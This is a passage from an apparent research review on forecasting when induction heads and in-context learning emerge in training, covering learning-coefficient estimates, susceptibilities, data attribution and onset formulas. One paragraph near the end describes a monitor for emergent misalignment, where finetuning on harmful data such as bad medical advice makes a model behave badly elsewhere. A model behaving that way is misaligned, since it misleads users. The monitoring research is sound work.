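If the largest variance is 4, for example, β_c is 0.25, which corresponds to a cluster width of 2. The centres start to separate when the clusters become narrower than the spread of the data in its widest direction. The signal is the ratio β/β_c, and the predicted change comes when it passes 1.

In one-layer transformers learning modular addition, the ratio passed 1 between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs. With the standard settings, the models generalised at about step 8,900. The crossing would have been a false alarm in the three runs without weight decay, which never generalised. The ratio passed 1 just as early in those runs and ended higher than in any run that generalised.

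It is also a poor guide to timing. Training on 50% of the data instead of 30% delayed the crossing from step 37 to step 54, yet brought generalisation forward to step 1,250. Yang gets a rough forecast by also using the strength of weight decay, since the delay is proportional to that strength raised to the power −1.23. Most of that forecast comes from a setting known before training starts.

Yang also tested the ratio on image encoders and on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a language model's hidden states into more interpretable features. The autoencoders learned from a finished Pythia model, so the results describe the autoencoders' training, not Pythia's. The ratio is hard to apply directly to a language model because the hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. In the Pythia layer Yang examined, the largest variance was about 380 times the average.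 A new probe therefore starts beyond the threshold, so there is no crossing to detect.

### Tests on induction

In language models, general measures such as weight norms and spectra seem to track overall training progress more than the approach of a particular capability. Without weight decay, weight norms tend to rise throughout pretraining. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) attributes the stabilization of spectra to this growth, which makes each update small relative to the weights it changes. A one-layer transformer's norm would presumably rise in the same way, even though the model can never form an induction circuit.

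*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) tracked stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is high when a matrix stretches many directions about equally. For the query and key matrices, which determine where heads attend, stable rank settled within the first quarter of training in every model, at a level that depended on the optimiser. Because this pattern was common to all models, it cannot by itself show when a particular one will acquire in-context learning, though the timing is suggestive because induction heads also tend to form early.

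*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) proposes that changes in weight norm explain both why grokking is delayed and why abilities appear suddenly as models grow. This remains a hypothesis. To support a forecast of induction, the norm would have to predict differences in onset between runs with the same training settings.

The closest direct evidence comes from weights chosen for their role in the circuit, such as the output parameter that grows early in Muşat and colleagues' simplified network, or the key weights in linear attention. An observer can identify these weights only by knowing what the finished solution looks like.

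In ordinary transformers, K-composition measures how strongly the output of a previous-token head feeds into the keys of an induction head. Researchers compute it from the product of the two heads' weight matrices. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that Wang and colleagues used it to study how the induction circuit emerges. Unlike attention scores, it measures coordination between layers, so it could in principle reveal a delay that the previous-token score misses. But it lacks the main advantage of norms and spectra, which is that researchers can compute them without first identifying the two heads.

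Hennick and Corlouer derived more general spectral warnings for four kinds of transition, but according to Howe, they reported no lead times or false-alarm rates. A useful test on induction would compare such a measure with the previous-token score across many seeds, and include runs with the same weight decay in which the induction circuit cannot form.

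## Does the learning coefficient move before in-context learning appears?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is another signal that researchers can compute without knowing which attention heads matter. It measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights. A lower LLC means there are more ways to change the weights without changing the loss. Researchers have tracked the LLC throughout the training of a language model that forms the induction circuit, so we can directly compare when the LLC changes with when the heads form.

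### How quickly the volume of good weights shrinks

Take all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum, and let V(ε) be their volume. The volume shrinks as ε shrinks, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The LLC is the exponent of ε in the volume of nearby weights whose loss stays within ε of the minimum, though some landscapes add a logarithmic factor to that volume. With a single weight w and a minimum loss of zero at w = 0, the volume is just the length of a range. If the loss is w², it stays below ε for w between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is ¼. Tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the range from 0.2 to 0.02 for w², but only from 0.63 to 0.2 for w⁴. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the LLC.

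Valleys of different steepness can have the same LLC. The valley of 100w² is much narrower than that of w², but its width also shrinks like √ε, so its LLC is still ½. The LLC can also be lower than the number of weights suggests. The product model has two weights and a loss of ½(1 − ab)², but raising one weight and lowering the other to match keeps ab at 1. The loss therefore constrains only one direction, and the LLC is ½ instead of 1.

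Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is half as far above the minimum. It therefore also measures the complexity of a solution, and this is why it might change in stages. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution after n samples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but an LLC 5 higher. Bayesian inference favors the solution with the lower LLC until there are about 4,200 training examples, and then favors the one with the lower loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this comparison to grokking, where solutions with about the same training loss can be ranked by their LLCs. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang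 et al., 2024) uses it as an analogy for ordinary training, which is not Bayesian inference.

### Estimating the coefficient from a checkpoint

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for millions of weights. Instead, a sampling program starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps, each combining a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise. If many directions are free, the sampler can wander without raising the loss much. The estimate is

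λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. Without the pull, the average loss would be 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula returns ½ and ¼ as it should.

The formula assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The sampler may then find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the case of a plain slope with no curvature:

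λ̂ = −(nβ)² h² ‖g‖²

Here ‖g‖ is the slope's steepness and h is how far the pull lets the sampler move. With nβ = 20, h = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 0.5, the estimate is −1, although a true LLC cannot be negative. Doubling h makes it −4. A change in steepness during training could therefore change the estimate even if degeneracy stays the same.

Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when the pull was strong enough, but they call the reason an open problem.

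### Five stages of a small language model

Their language model has about 3 million weights, and its only processing layers are two attention layers. They trained it on a filtered collection of text, estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, and placed a stage boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve was flat. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads within each stage.

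| Training steps | What developed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions based on which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common three- and four-token sequences; use of position; early coordination between the heads of the future circuit |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token scores rise in two first-layer heads, while the LLC falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Previous-token scores keep rising; prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads; in-context learning appears |
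| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The early coordination shows up in K-composition, the measure of how strongly one head's output feeds into another's keys. Hoogland and colleagues compute it as

K-composition = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

W_OV describes what the first-layer head copies forward, and W_QK describes how the second-layer head compares positions. According to *Embryology of a Language Model*, which studies the same model, the score rose gradually from about step 2,000 and changed slope sharply around step 8,500.

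Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before outputs or attention patterns changed measurably, although they also saw a small increase in previous-token attention in the same stage. The layers began to coordinate before previous-token attention became strong, which roughly matches the solvable models, where the second-layer match starts to grow first. But the two attention scores rose in the opposite order, with previous-token attention ahead of prefix matching. This might be expected on ordinary text, where previous-token attention is useful by itself.

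### How much warning would the fall in LLC have given?

The LLC began to fall around step 6,500, and the stage in which in-context learning appeared began around step 8,500. An alarm at the start of the fall would have given about 2,000 steps of warning before that stage. The warning would be longer if measured to an onset threshold inside the stage, up to 10,500 steps if onset came at the very end. In practice the warning would be shorter, because an observer can't recognise a peak until the curve has clearly turned down. If that took 500 steps, about 1,500 would remain before the stage began.

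This lead was found in hindsight. Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates from the whole run, so estimates from after step 6,500 helped to locate the boundary there. They acknowledge that the boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is taken against time or its logarithm, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. An observer at step 900 would also have seen a plateau, but could not have told from the LLC that in-context learning was still thousands of steps away.

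The same four early stages appeared in all five seeds. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a run whose LLC falls early also acquires in-context learning early, which a forecaster needs to know. There is also no false-alarm rate, because Hoogland and colleagues set no alarm rule. They could have tested one on their one-layer model, a natural control because it can't form the induction circuit. Howe therefore classes the work as retrospective detection of stages.

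### A model in which the LLC rises instead

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked a transformer with about 50,000 weights on in-context linear regression, where the model must infer a rule from pairs of x and y. During the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict without using the context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it acquired in-context learning and its LLC rose. The LLC then fell markedly until step 320,000, while the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs.

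An alarm triggered by the first sustained fall in the LLC would therefore have gone off early in the language model and around step 40,000 in the regression model, after the ability had appeared. Triggering it on a rise instead wouldn't help much, since the LLC rose as the model learned. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 were also clearly visible in the loss, so the LLC added little warning here.

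The later fall plausibly happened because many weights in the model's final normalisation layer went to zero, which made its output insensitive to other weights as well. The fall in the language model is harder to explain. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may involve interactions between heads, but they did not test this. The Bayesian account mainly describes changes in which a model lowers its loss by becoming more complex, which would raise the LLC. Without a theory of the falls, we have little reason to assume that the next model's LLC will fall before in-context learning appears.

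### One coefficient for each head

A single LLC for the whole model reflects the induction circuit along with everything else the model is learning. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates a separate LLC for each head in the same kind of language model by letting the sampler change only that head's weights.

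The heads' LLC curves were similar at first and then diverged. A clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' functions: previous-token heads, induction heads, and heads that had memorised common sequences. Induction heads ended with a low LLC, as one might expect of heads that follow a simple rule. But the algorithm used the whole of each curve, and the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour in the finished model, so the result doesn't show how early an observer could have identified a future induction head.

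A more promising variant compares the LLC on two kinds of text. Wang and colleagues measured each head's LLC on ordinary text and on text generated by a one-layer model. The two measurements were similar early in training but began to diverge around the stage from 6,500 to 8,500 steps, before most of the rise in prefix matching. They interpret this as the heads losing information about patterns simple enough for a one-layer model. Wang and colleagues did not use this gap as an alarm, but it might be less prone to false alarms than the whole-model LLC because it compares the model with one that cannot form the circuit.

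They also warn that nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so they trust the ordering of the heads more than the estimated values.

### Susceptibilities

The same sampling can link heads to particular kinds of text. For a head and a token in context, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(change in overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss)

where the covariance is taken over random changes to that head's weights. If changes that damage the model overall do even more damage on this token, χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Up to a constant factor, χ also approximates how much the head's LLC would change if the token became slightly more common in that context.

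*Structural Inference* (2025) computed susceptibilities for many tokens and looked for the main patterns in the results. The second-strongest pattern picked out the heads of the induction circuit in all four seeds, without anyone specifying them in advance. This is an advantage over the prefix-matching score for finding the circuit, but it doesn't show whether susceptibilities can predict when the circuit will form.

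*Embryology of a Language Model* tracked susceptibilities through training. The average susceptibility for induction patterns (repeated pairs of tokens that are not generally common) stayed small until about step 2,000, rose slowly, and then rose rapidly shortly before step 10,000. The slow rise began about 6,500 steps before the stage in which in-context learning appeared, at about the same time as the rise in K-composition. But the researchers had to separate induction patterns from the rest of the text to see the early rise in susceptibility. On a map that placed tokens with similar susceptibilities close together, induction patterns were still mixed with other tokens at step 9,000 and had clearly separated by step 17,500. This separation, which an observer might notice without knowing about induction, therefore appeared together with in-context learning.

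These text patterns causally influence when the circuit forms. The circuit formed sooner when Wang and Murfet gave extra weight in training to the tokens most associated with it, and formed later or not at all when they reduced those tokens' weight. This does not establish how well susceptibilities measured during a run would predict when the circuit will form.

### Does influence between examples change first?

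Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured something closely related: how strongly the losses on two examples rise and fall together as the sampler changes the weights. They expected this influence to peak when a model moves from one solution to another. If the sampler spends a share p of its time in the new solution, the switch between solutions contributes

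p(1 − p) × (difference in loss on example 1) × (difference in loss on example 2)

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. It is already 0.09 when p is 0.1, so some rise before the midpoint is possible in principle.

To test the timing, Lee and colleagues retrained Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. On repeated random sequences, influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then settled, while influence involving unrepeated tokens hardly changed. However, the induction scores of the heads that became induction heads began to rise just before the influence did, so in this run tracking influence would have given less warning than tracking those heads' scores.

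Results from the original Pythia checkpoints seem different, with influence between induction tokens beginning to shift as early as step 128. But there the researchers counted any repeated pair of tokens as induction, including common pairs that a model can predict without using the earlier occurrence, so the early shift may partly reflect the model learning common pairs.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues gives more support for an early signal. In a model with 3 million weights, losses on different induction tokens became correlated gradually for about 2,000 steps and faster after that, while induction heads formed only at around step 7,000. They then retrained the model several times, each time giving induction tokens four times their usual weight during a different 500-step window. Early windows delayed the heads or stopped stable ones from forming, a window starting at step 2,000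 made little difference to when they formed, and windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 brought them forward, to as early as step 5,000. The correlations thus indicated when the model could benefit from more induction data. Lee and colleagues did not use them to predict the date of onset, and the induction score also rose gradually in this model, so how far the correlations lead depends on the threshold chosen.

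### What the LLC gains by not needing the circuit

Hoogland and colleagues present the LLC as an "unsupervised" alternative to measures derived from a known mechanism. It can help researchers discover things they weren't looking for. For instance, researchers used susceptibilities to find that the small language model had developed a way of counting spaces. But Hoogland and colleagues point out that someone still has to interpret a change after the LLC detects it. A forecaster needs that interpretation before the ability appears, and for now it can come only from earlier runs in which the same change preceded the same ability.

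Estimating the LLC also takes a lot of computation. At each checkpoint of the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 sampling chains of 200 steps, or 4,000 gradient calculations. This took about 200 hours for the whole run on one A100 GPU. With fewer chains, they reduced the time to about 2 hours per run on Google's specialised AI chips. Their previous-token score required only running the model on 10,000 short random sequences.

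Compute matters less than the sampling settings, which can change what the curve seems to show. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the sampler escapes to a better solution, and settings that work at the end of training can give runaway estimates at earlier checkpoints. In their calibration guide, Hoogland and colleagues tune the settings on a finished model and then check them on earlier checkpoints. Someone monitoring a new run would have to borrow settings from a previous one.

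Even noise from random data batches can reverse the curve's apparent direction. Cai trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and estimated a related quantity from the variance of the sampled losses. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected measure fell in all five runs. Noise from evaluating the loss on random batches made up 77.5% of the measure at epoch 40. After Cai subtracted this noise, all five runs showed a trough followed by a rise. An alarm based on whether the curve rises or falls would be very vulnerable to such errors.

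The learning coefficient is also harder to estimate in larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied the circuit that Pythia-1B uses to match brackets. With standard settings, sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the region near the original weights. When they pulled the samples toward the original weights strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull itself.

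Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the sampling to weights that preserved the predictions, and compared changes in each component's geometry with changes in how much the model relied on it. Their counterpart to the LLC, a count of constrained directions, tracked these changes moderately well for components outside the circuit (median correlation 0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). They explain that a circuit component becomes more important by growing along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't add to the count. They studied an ability other than in-context learning and compared simultaneous changes, but the result suggests that an LLC-like measure could miss growth in the components that matter for forecasting.

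As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a prospective test of the LLC as a warning of in-context learning. Such a test would be feasible for small models. Estimating the LLC throughout a run would take about 2 hours of chip time, so 30 runs that differ only in their seed would take about 60 hours. Controls that cannot form the circuit would add a similar amount of time per run.

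## How much can be predicted before training starts?

Researchers can compute the learning coefficient and the other signals discussed so far only once a run is under way. They can make a forecast from the run's configuration before the first step, with almost no compute, so a hidden signal is worth measuring only if it improves on that baseline.

### A formula with two settings

Aoyama and colleagues fitted such a forecast from the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context length C (tokens per sequence). They trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text. For the smallest models, they tried batch sizes from 4 to 512 and context lengths from 4 to 2,048, varying one setting at a time.

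Onset was dated by fitting three connected straight lines to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score: a flat start, a steep rise and a levelling off. Onset is the first join, or knot, where the rise starts. It therefore comes earlier than the point where the score crosses a threshold set partway up, but it can't be located until the rise is over.

They added six public Pythia models, left out the runs that never formed induction heads, and fitted a formula to the remaining 35:

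updates at onset = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each update uses B × C tokens, so the number of tokens at onset is

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where T = e^13.26, or about 574,000. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. Larger updates therefore help, but less than in proportion to their size.

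This effect of context length seems to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, who found that longer sequences lengthened the plateau in their model. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that in ordinary text, a longer context helps by putting more tokens into each update and more repeated word pairs into each sequence, but also gives the head more positions to search. The artificial task used by Zucchet and colleagues mostly isolates this last effect.

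Pythia used a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, so the formula gives

N = 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens

or about 390 updates. (The unrounded coefficients give about 410.) In the public checkpoints, Howe reports a prefix-matching score of only 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. The jump falls between the same two checkpoints in all five sets that Howe examined. The real rise therefore began somewhere between 1.3 and 2.6 times as late as the formula says. That is the right order of magnitude, though Pythia is not an independent test, because it helped to set the coefficients.

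### How wrong can one forecast be?

Predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but a forecast for a single run is less accurate than this suggests, because the onsets range from roughly ten million tokens to a billion. If they were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, that correlation would still leave a typical error of about 25%.

Counting in tokens also makes the formula's fit look better. Observed and predicted updates are both multiplied by the same known number, B × C, which widens the range of both without making any forecast more accurate. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and tested it on the other seven, it explained 77–93% of the variation in updates, depending on which seven they held out.

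They also trained six configurations with three seeds each, so the error for each configuration can be calculated. The formula column uses the unrounded coefficients.

| Batch size, context | Formula (updates) | Observed (updates) | Observed ÷ formula | Typical variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 1.27 | 15% |
| 16, 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 16, 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 1.11 | 7% |
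| 16, 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 1.51 | 2% |
| 128, 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | 0.72 | 5% |
| 512, 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 1.00 | 8% |

In the two worst cases, the formula's error is much larger than the difference between seeds, so it comes from the formula rather than chance, though part of it may come from the spacing of the checkpoints. With a batch size of 128, onset fell at about 127 million tokens, but the nearest checkpoints were at 100 and 200 million, so the exact onset depends on the fitted lines.

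Putting more tokens in each update also seems to help less as updates grow. Under the formula, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have cut the number of updates before onset by 35%, but it cut them by only 11%. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 should have cut them by 40%, but cut them by only 16%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that at very large contexts the harder search begins to outweigh the benefit of larger updates and could even delay onset. This may be why the formula predicts too early an onset for Pythia, which has both a large batch and a long context.

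The formula has no term for model size because adding one didn't improve the fit. The estimated effect of size is still compatible with a tenfold larger model reaching onset anywhere from 26% earlier to 33% later. The Pythia models can't narrow this range much because they have no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

Finer checkpoints suggest that size does affect when induction heads form in very small models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* retrained four Pythia models with their original settings. The 14-million-weight model's main induction head formed between about steps 1,200 and 2,000, while the 160-million-weight model's had formed by about step 800. The formula predicts the same step for both. The smallest model that Aoyama and colleagues trained had 50 million weights, so a forecaster shouldn't extend the formula far below that size.

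### When there is no onset to wait for

A formula fitted only to runs that formed induction heads gives a date even for runs that never will. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 16, it puts onset at about 10 million tokens. Aoyama and colleagues trained that model on a billion tokens and found no induction heads. (Prefix-matching scores need care at such short contexts, because a head with only four positions to choose from gives each of them a quarter of its attention by chance.)

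The likely reason is the text. Over 95% of the 16-token chunks contained no repeated word pair, so copying almost never paid. Aoyama and colleagues describe this with two quantities:

- Frequency, P_A = the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context.
- Reliability, P_B = the share of those repeats in which the next token is also the same as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. B follows A both times and F follows E both times, but the second B has a new successor and the second F has none. The reliability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

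To find out how much repetition is enough, they generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web text, while forcing the second half of each 64-token sequence to have a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models, one for each combination, and fitted a curve to the highest prefix-matching score at the end of training. The curve passes through a score of 0.5 at

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

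The required reliability is about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.89 at 0.01. Reliability matters more than frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, models formed induction heads once reliability reached 0.3, but a reliability of 0.1 was too low at every frequency.

The boundary doesn't carry over to ordinary text, so measuring these two numbers on a new dataset isn't enough to predict whether induction heads will form. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their main experiment, 64-token sequences have an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. The boundary would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on this text with a context of 64 did form induction heads. Even at a context of 1,024, the text's reliability is 0.14, below the required 0.21.

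One plausible reason is that repetition in real text is uneven. A name or technical term may recur reliably in one document while most documents contain little repetition, and an average doesn't show this. In the artificial text, every token had the same rates. For natural text, Aoyama and colleagues suggest much lower thresholds, between 0.1 and 0.2 for frequency and between 0.1 and 0.15 for reliability, but even these don't fit the 64-token average well.

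Near the boundary, whether induction heads form depends on other properties of the text. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from nine artificial sources and set frequency to 0.1 and reliability to 0.3. Induction heads formed with only one source, which had word-like categories and a few very common tokens among many rare ones, as natural language does. With both rates at 0.1, no source produced them. With both at 0.9, they formed whenever each token's probabilities depended on the token before it. When the source drew every token independently, prefix-matching scores stayed low, but other measures showed some copying, so those models may have copied by a different mechanism.

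These results are safest to use at the extremes. Howe's models never formed induction heads when the training text contained no deliberate repetition, so a forecaster could have ruled out onset in that case before training. Closer to the boundary, a model that has formed no induction heads by the end of its training run might still form them if trained longer.

### What kind of text builds the circuit?

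Onset might be sudden because the model happens to meet some unusually helpful text just before it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* tested this by estimating how much each training sample contributed to a particular head. The influence of a sample z is

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that sample, f measures how strongly the head promotes the correct token on repeated random sequences, and H is the curvature of the loss. The calculation covers only the head's own weights. A sample scores highly if giving it more weight in training would strengthen the head's copying.

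The most influential samples were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, code, database rows and strings of repeated characters. The top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. The researchers then retrained the models to check that these samples mattered. Ignoring high-influence samples, at most 10% of all samples, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. The in-context learning score changed along with the heads.

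Influential samples were spread evenly through the period studied, with no cluster before the jump. Samples from other stages also worked when the researchers moved them into the middle of the 14-million-weight model's transition (steps 1,400–1,500). The induction score still rose noticeably when they randomly masked 95% of the samples in that window to keep them from affecting the weights.

This is good evidence that no special batch triggers the change. But the 95% result is less surprising than it sounds, because the remaining 5% is still about 51 sequences per update. If masking has the same effect as making the batch 20 times smaller, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues implies that formation would still happen but need about three times as many updates.

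A sample's effect can depend on when the model trains on it, even though useful samples are spread evenly through training. Training text is normally shuffled, so every stage contains much the same mixture. Yet Lee and colleagues found that extra weight on induction tokens delayed the formation of induction heads when it was applied early in training and sped it up when it was applied later.

Wang and Murfet changed how strongly training rewarded copying. They used susceptibilities from Hoogland and colleagues' trained small language model to find the tokens most strongly associated with the induction circuit. They then retrained the model with those tokens' losses multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4 throughout the run, using four seeds for each multiplier.

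| Weight on induction tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads form |
| 1 | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Earlier formation and higher prefix-matching scores |
| 4 | Earlier formation and higher scores, often with three induction heads |

Even at a weight of 0, the repeated text stayed in the model's context, but training no longer rewarded the model for predicting it. Previous-token scores changed similarly to prefix-matching scores, so in this model the previous-token heads also depended on induction text. The intervention had side effects, changing how the model responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

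One result from Aoyama and colleagues seems to conflict with these experiments. When they varied the share of 64-token chunks containing a repeated word pair, more repetition made the rise steeper but didn't significantly change when it began. However, the comparison included only seven onsets, which tended to come earlier with more repetition (rank correlation −0.64). A steeper rise also reaches any fixed threshold sooner, even if it starts at the same time.

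### Does something accumulate?

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* concludes that the circuit develops by "steady accumulation" and that the jump comes once the model has seen a critical number of tokens. The product model shows that a steady supply of data can produce a sudden change.

The number of tokens seen before onset varies with batch size and context length. Onset came at about 21 million tokens with a batch size of 16 and a context of 64, and at about 426 million with a batch size of 512 and a context of 1,024. Aoyama and colleagues therefore propose predicting onset from "token-weighted updates". Each update adds B^0.37 × C^0.62 to a running total, where B is the batch size and C is the context length, and onset comes when the total reaches a threshold T.

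One test of this, which they did not run, is to change the batch size partway through training. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, each update adds about 205 to the running total, so onset should come after 2,800 updates. If the batch size rose to 128 after the first 1,000 updates, each later update would add about 443, and onset should come at about update 1,830. An onset far from that point would mean that the running total doesn't describe what builds up inside the network.

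The small differences between seeds favour some kind of accumulation. Dong's account, in which the last parts of a circuit align in a single chance event, implies much more variation. If such an event were equally likely at every step, the standard deviation of the waiting time would be about as large as its average. Across the six configurations above, the standard deviation was between 2% and 16% of the average.

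### Differences that the configuration leaves out

Howe's 30 runs with identical settings reached onset between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A formula based only on those settings must predict the same onset step for all 30. Someone who already knew this range could predict step 6,525 every time and never be wrong by more than 875 steps, or 13%. This baseline is hard for a hidden progress measure to beat, but it is available only to someone who has trained the same configuration before.

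The formula also can't account for some changes made during a run. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* inserted artificial repetitive text shortly before or during the formation of induction heads in four Pythia models. By the end of the window, induction scores were 10–16% higher than in unmodified runs. The formula's forecast would have stayed the same because batch size and context length had not changed.

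The learning rate is missing from the formula too. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate in all their models, so they could not estimate its effect. In Howe's experiments, halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the previous-token alarm and onset. An engineer who lowers it halfway through the plateau would therefore need a new forecast, and could not tell from the original configuration how far the circuit had developed by then.

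## How far ahead can onset be forecast within a single training run?

A forecast based only on the configuration is the same for all 30 of Howe's seeds. Howe therefore asked whether a signal measured during each run could separate runs with early onset from those with late onset, and how long before onset it could do so. As of December 2026, this appears to be the only published work that scores within-run forecasts of in-context learning.

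### What a forecast has to fix in advance

Howe's scoring rules make it hard to choose thresholds in hindsight. Onset is defined as a fixed level of copying, and each run gets a single alarm, so nobody can later pick the most favorable of several crossings. Howe also recorded each rule for the blind tests in a public repository before starting the runs that would test it, though no outside registry confirms the dates.

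Accuracy and lead need separate scores, because an alarm can detect a change reliably without giving any advance warning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built this kind of monitor for a different problem, in which further training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a language model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Their monitor measures how far the hidden states have shifted along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty. It missed only 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the behaviour crossed its threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a way to screen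 checkpoints that takes little compute.

A signal should also forecast onset better than elapsed training time does, since time is itself a predictor if most runs eventually acquire the ability. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) makes this comparison in small image classifiers that come to rely on a misleading shortcut. Measurements of the network's recent behaviour gave a warning that elapsed time alone did not. But the experiments could not provide a calibrated alarm threshold, or a false-alarm rate for one type of network.

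Estimating how often a forecast gives false alarms requires training runs in which in-context learning never emerges. Research on early signs of sudden shifts in natural systems has faced the same problem. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) showed that systems that shift purely by chance are more likely to display the supposed warning signs than identical systems that don't shift, so a collection of past shifts makes the signs look more reliable than they are. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that some common indicators, set to give false alarms 5% of the time, often caught only 5% of the real shifts, which is no better than random alarms.

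Howe therefore made some training runs fail on purpose, including 33 in the language-model experiments. Some of these runs lacked the training signal that rewards copying. Another way to make a run fail is to use an architecture that can't form the circuit.

### Turning past errors into an interval

A forecast also needs a margin of error. Howe used split-conformal prediction, a general method that turns a forecaster's past errors into an interval. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the recipe, which takes four steps here:

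1. Use some runs to choose a forecasting rule, such as "onset comes 975 steps after the alarm".
2. Apply the rule to n other runs, called calibration runs, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position k = c × (n + 1), rounded up, where c is the desired coverage, meaning the share of new runs whose onset should fall inside the interval.
4. For a new run, add this error to the forecast and subtract it from the forecast to get the two ends of the interval.

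In an invented example, nine calibration runs give errors of 20, 35, 50, 60, 80, 110, 140, 190 and 310 steps. For 80% coverage, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the margin is the eighth error, 190 steps. If the alarm in a new run goes off at step 5,400, the forecast is step 6,375 and the interval runs from 6,185 to 6,565. For 90% coverage, k is 9 and the margin grows to 310 steps. For 95%, k rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method gives no finite interval. It would need at least 19 calibration runs.

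The recipe works because the new run's error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten errors, so it has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest calibration error. This holds regardless of how the errors are distributed or how good the forecasts are. Even a worthless signal would get the promised coverage, but its intervals would be very wide, so the width of the interval shows whether the signal is useful.

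The coverage guarantee assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs together would not change any probabilities. It therefore applies to a new seed of the same configuration, but not to a run with a different learning rate.

### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

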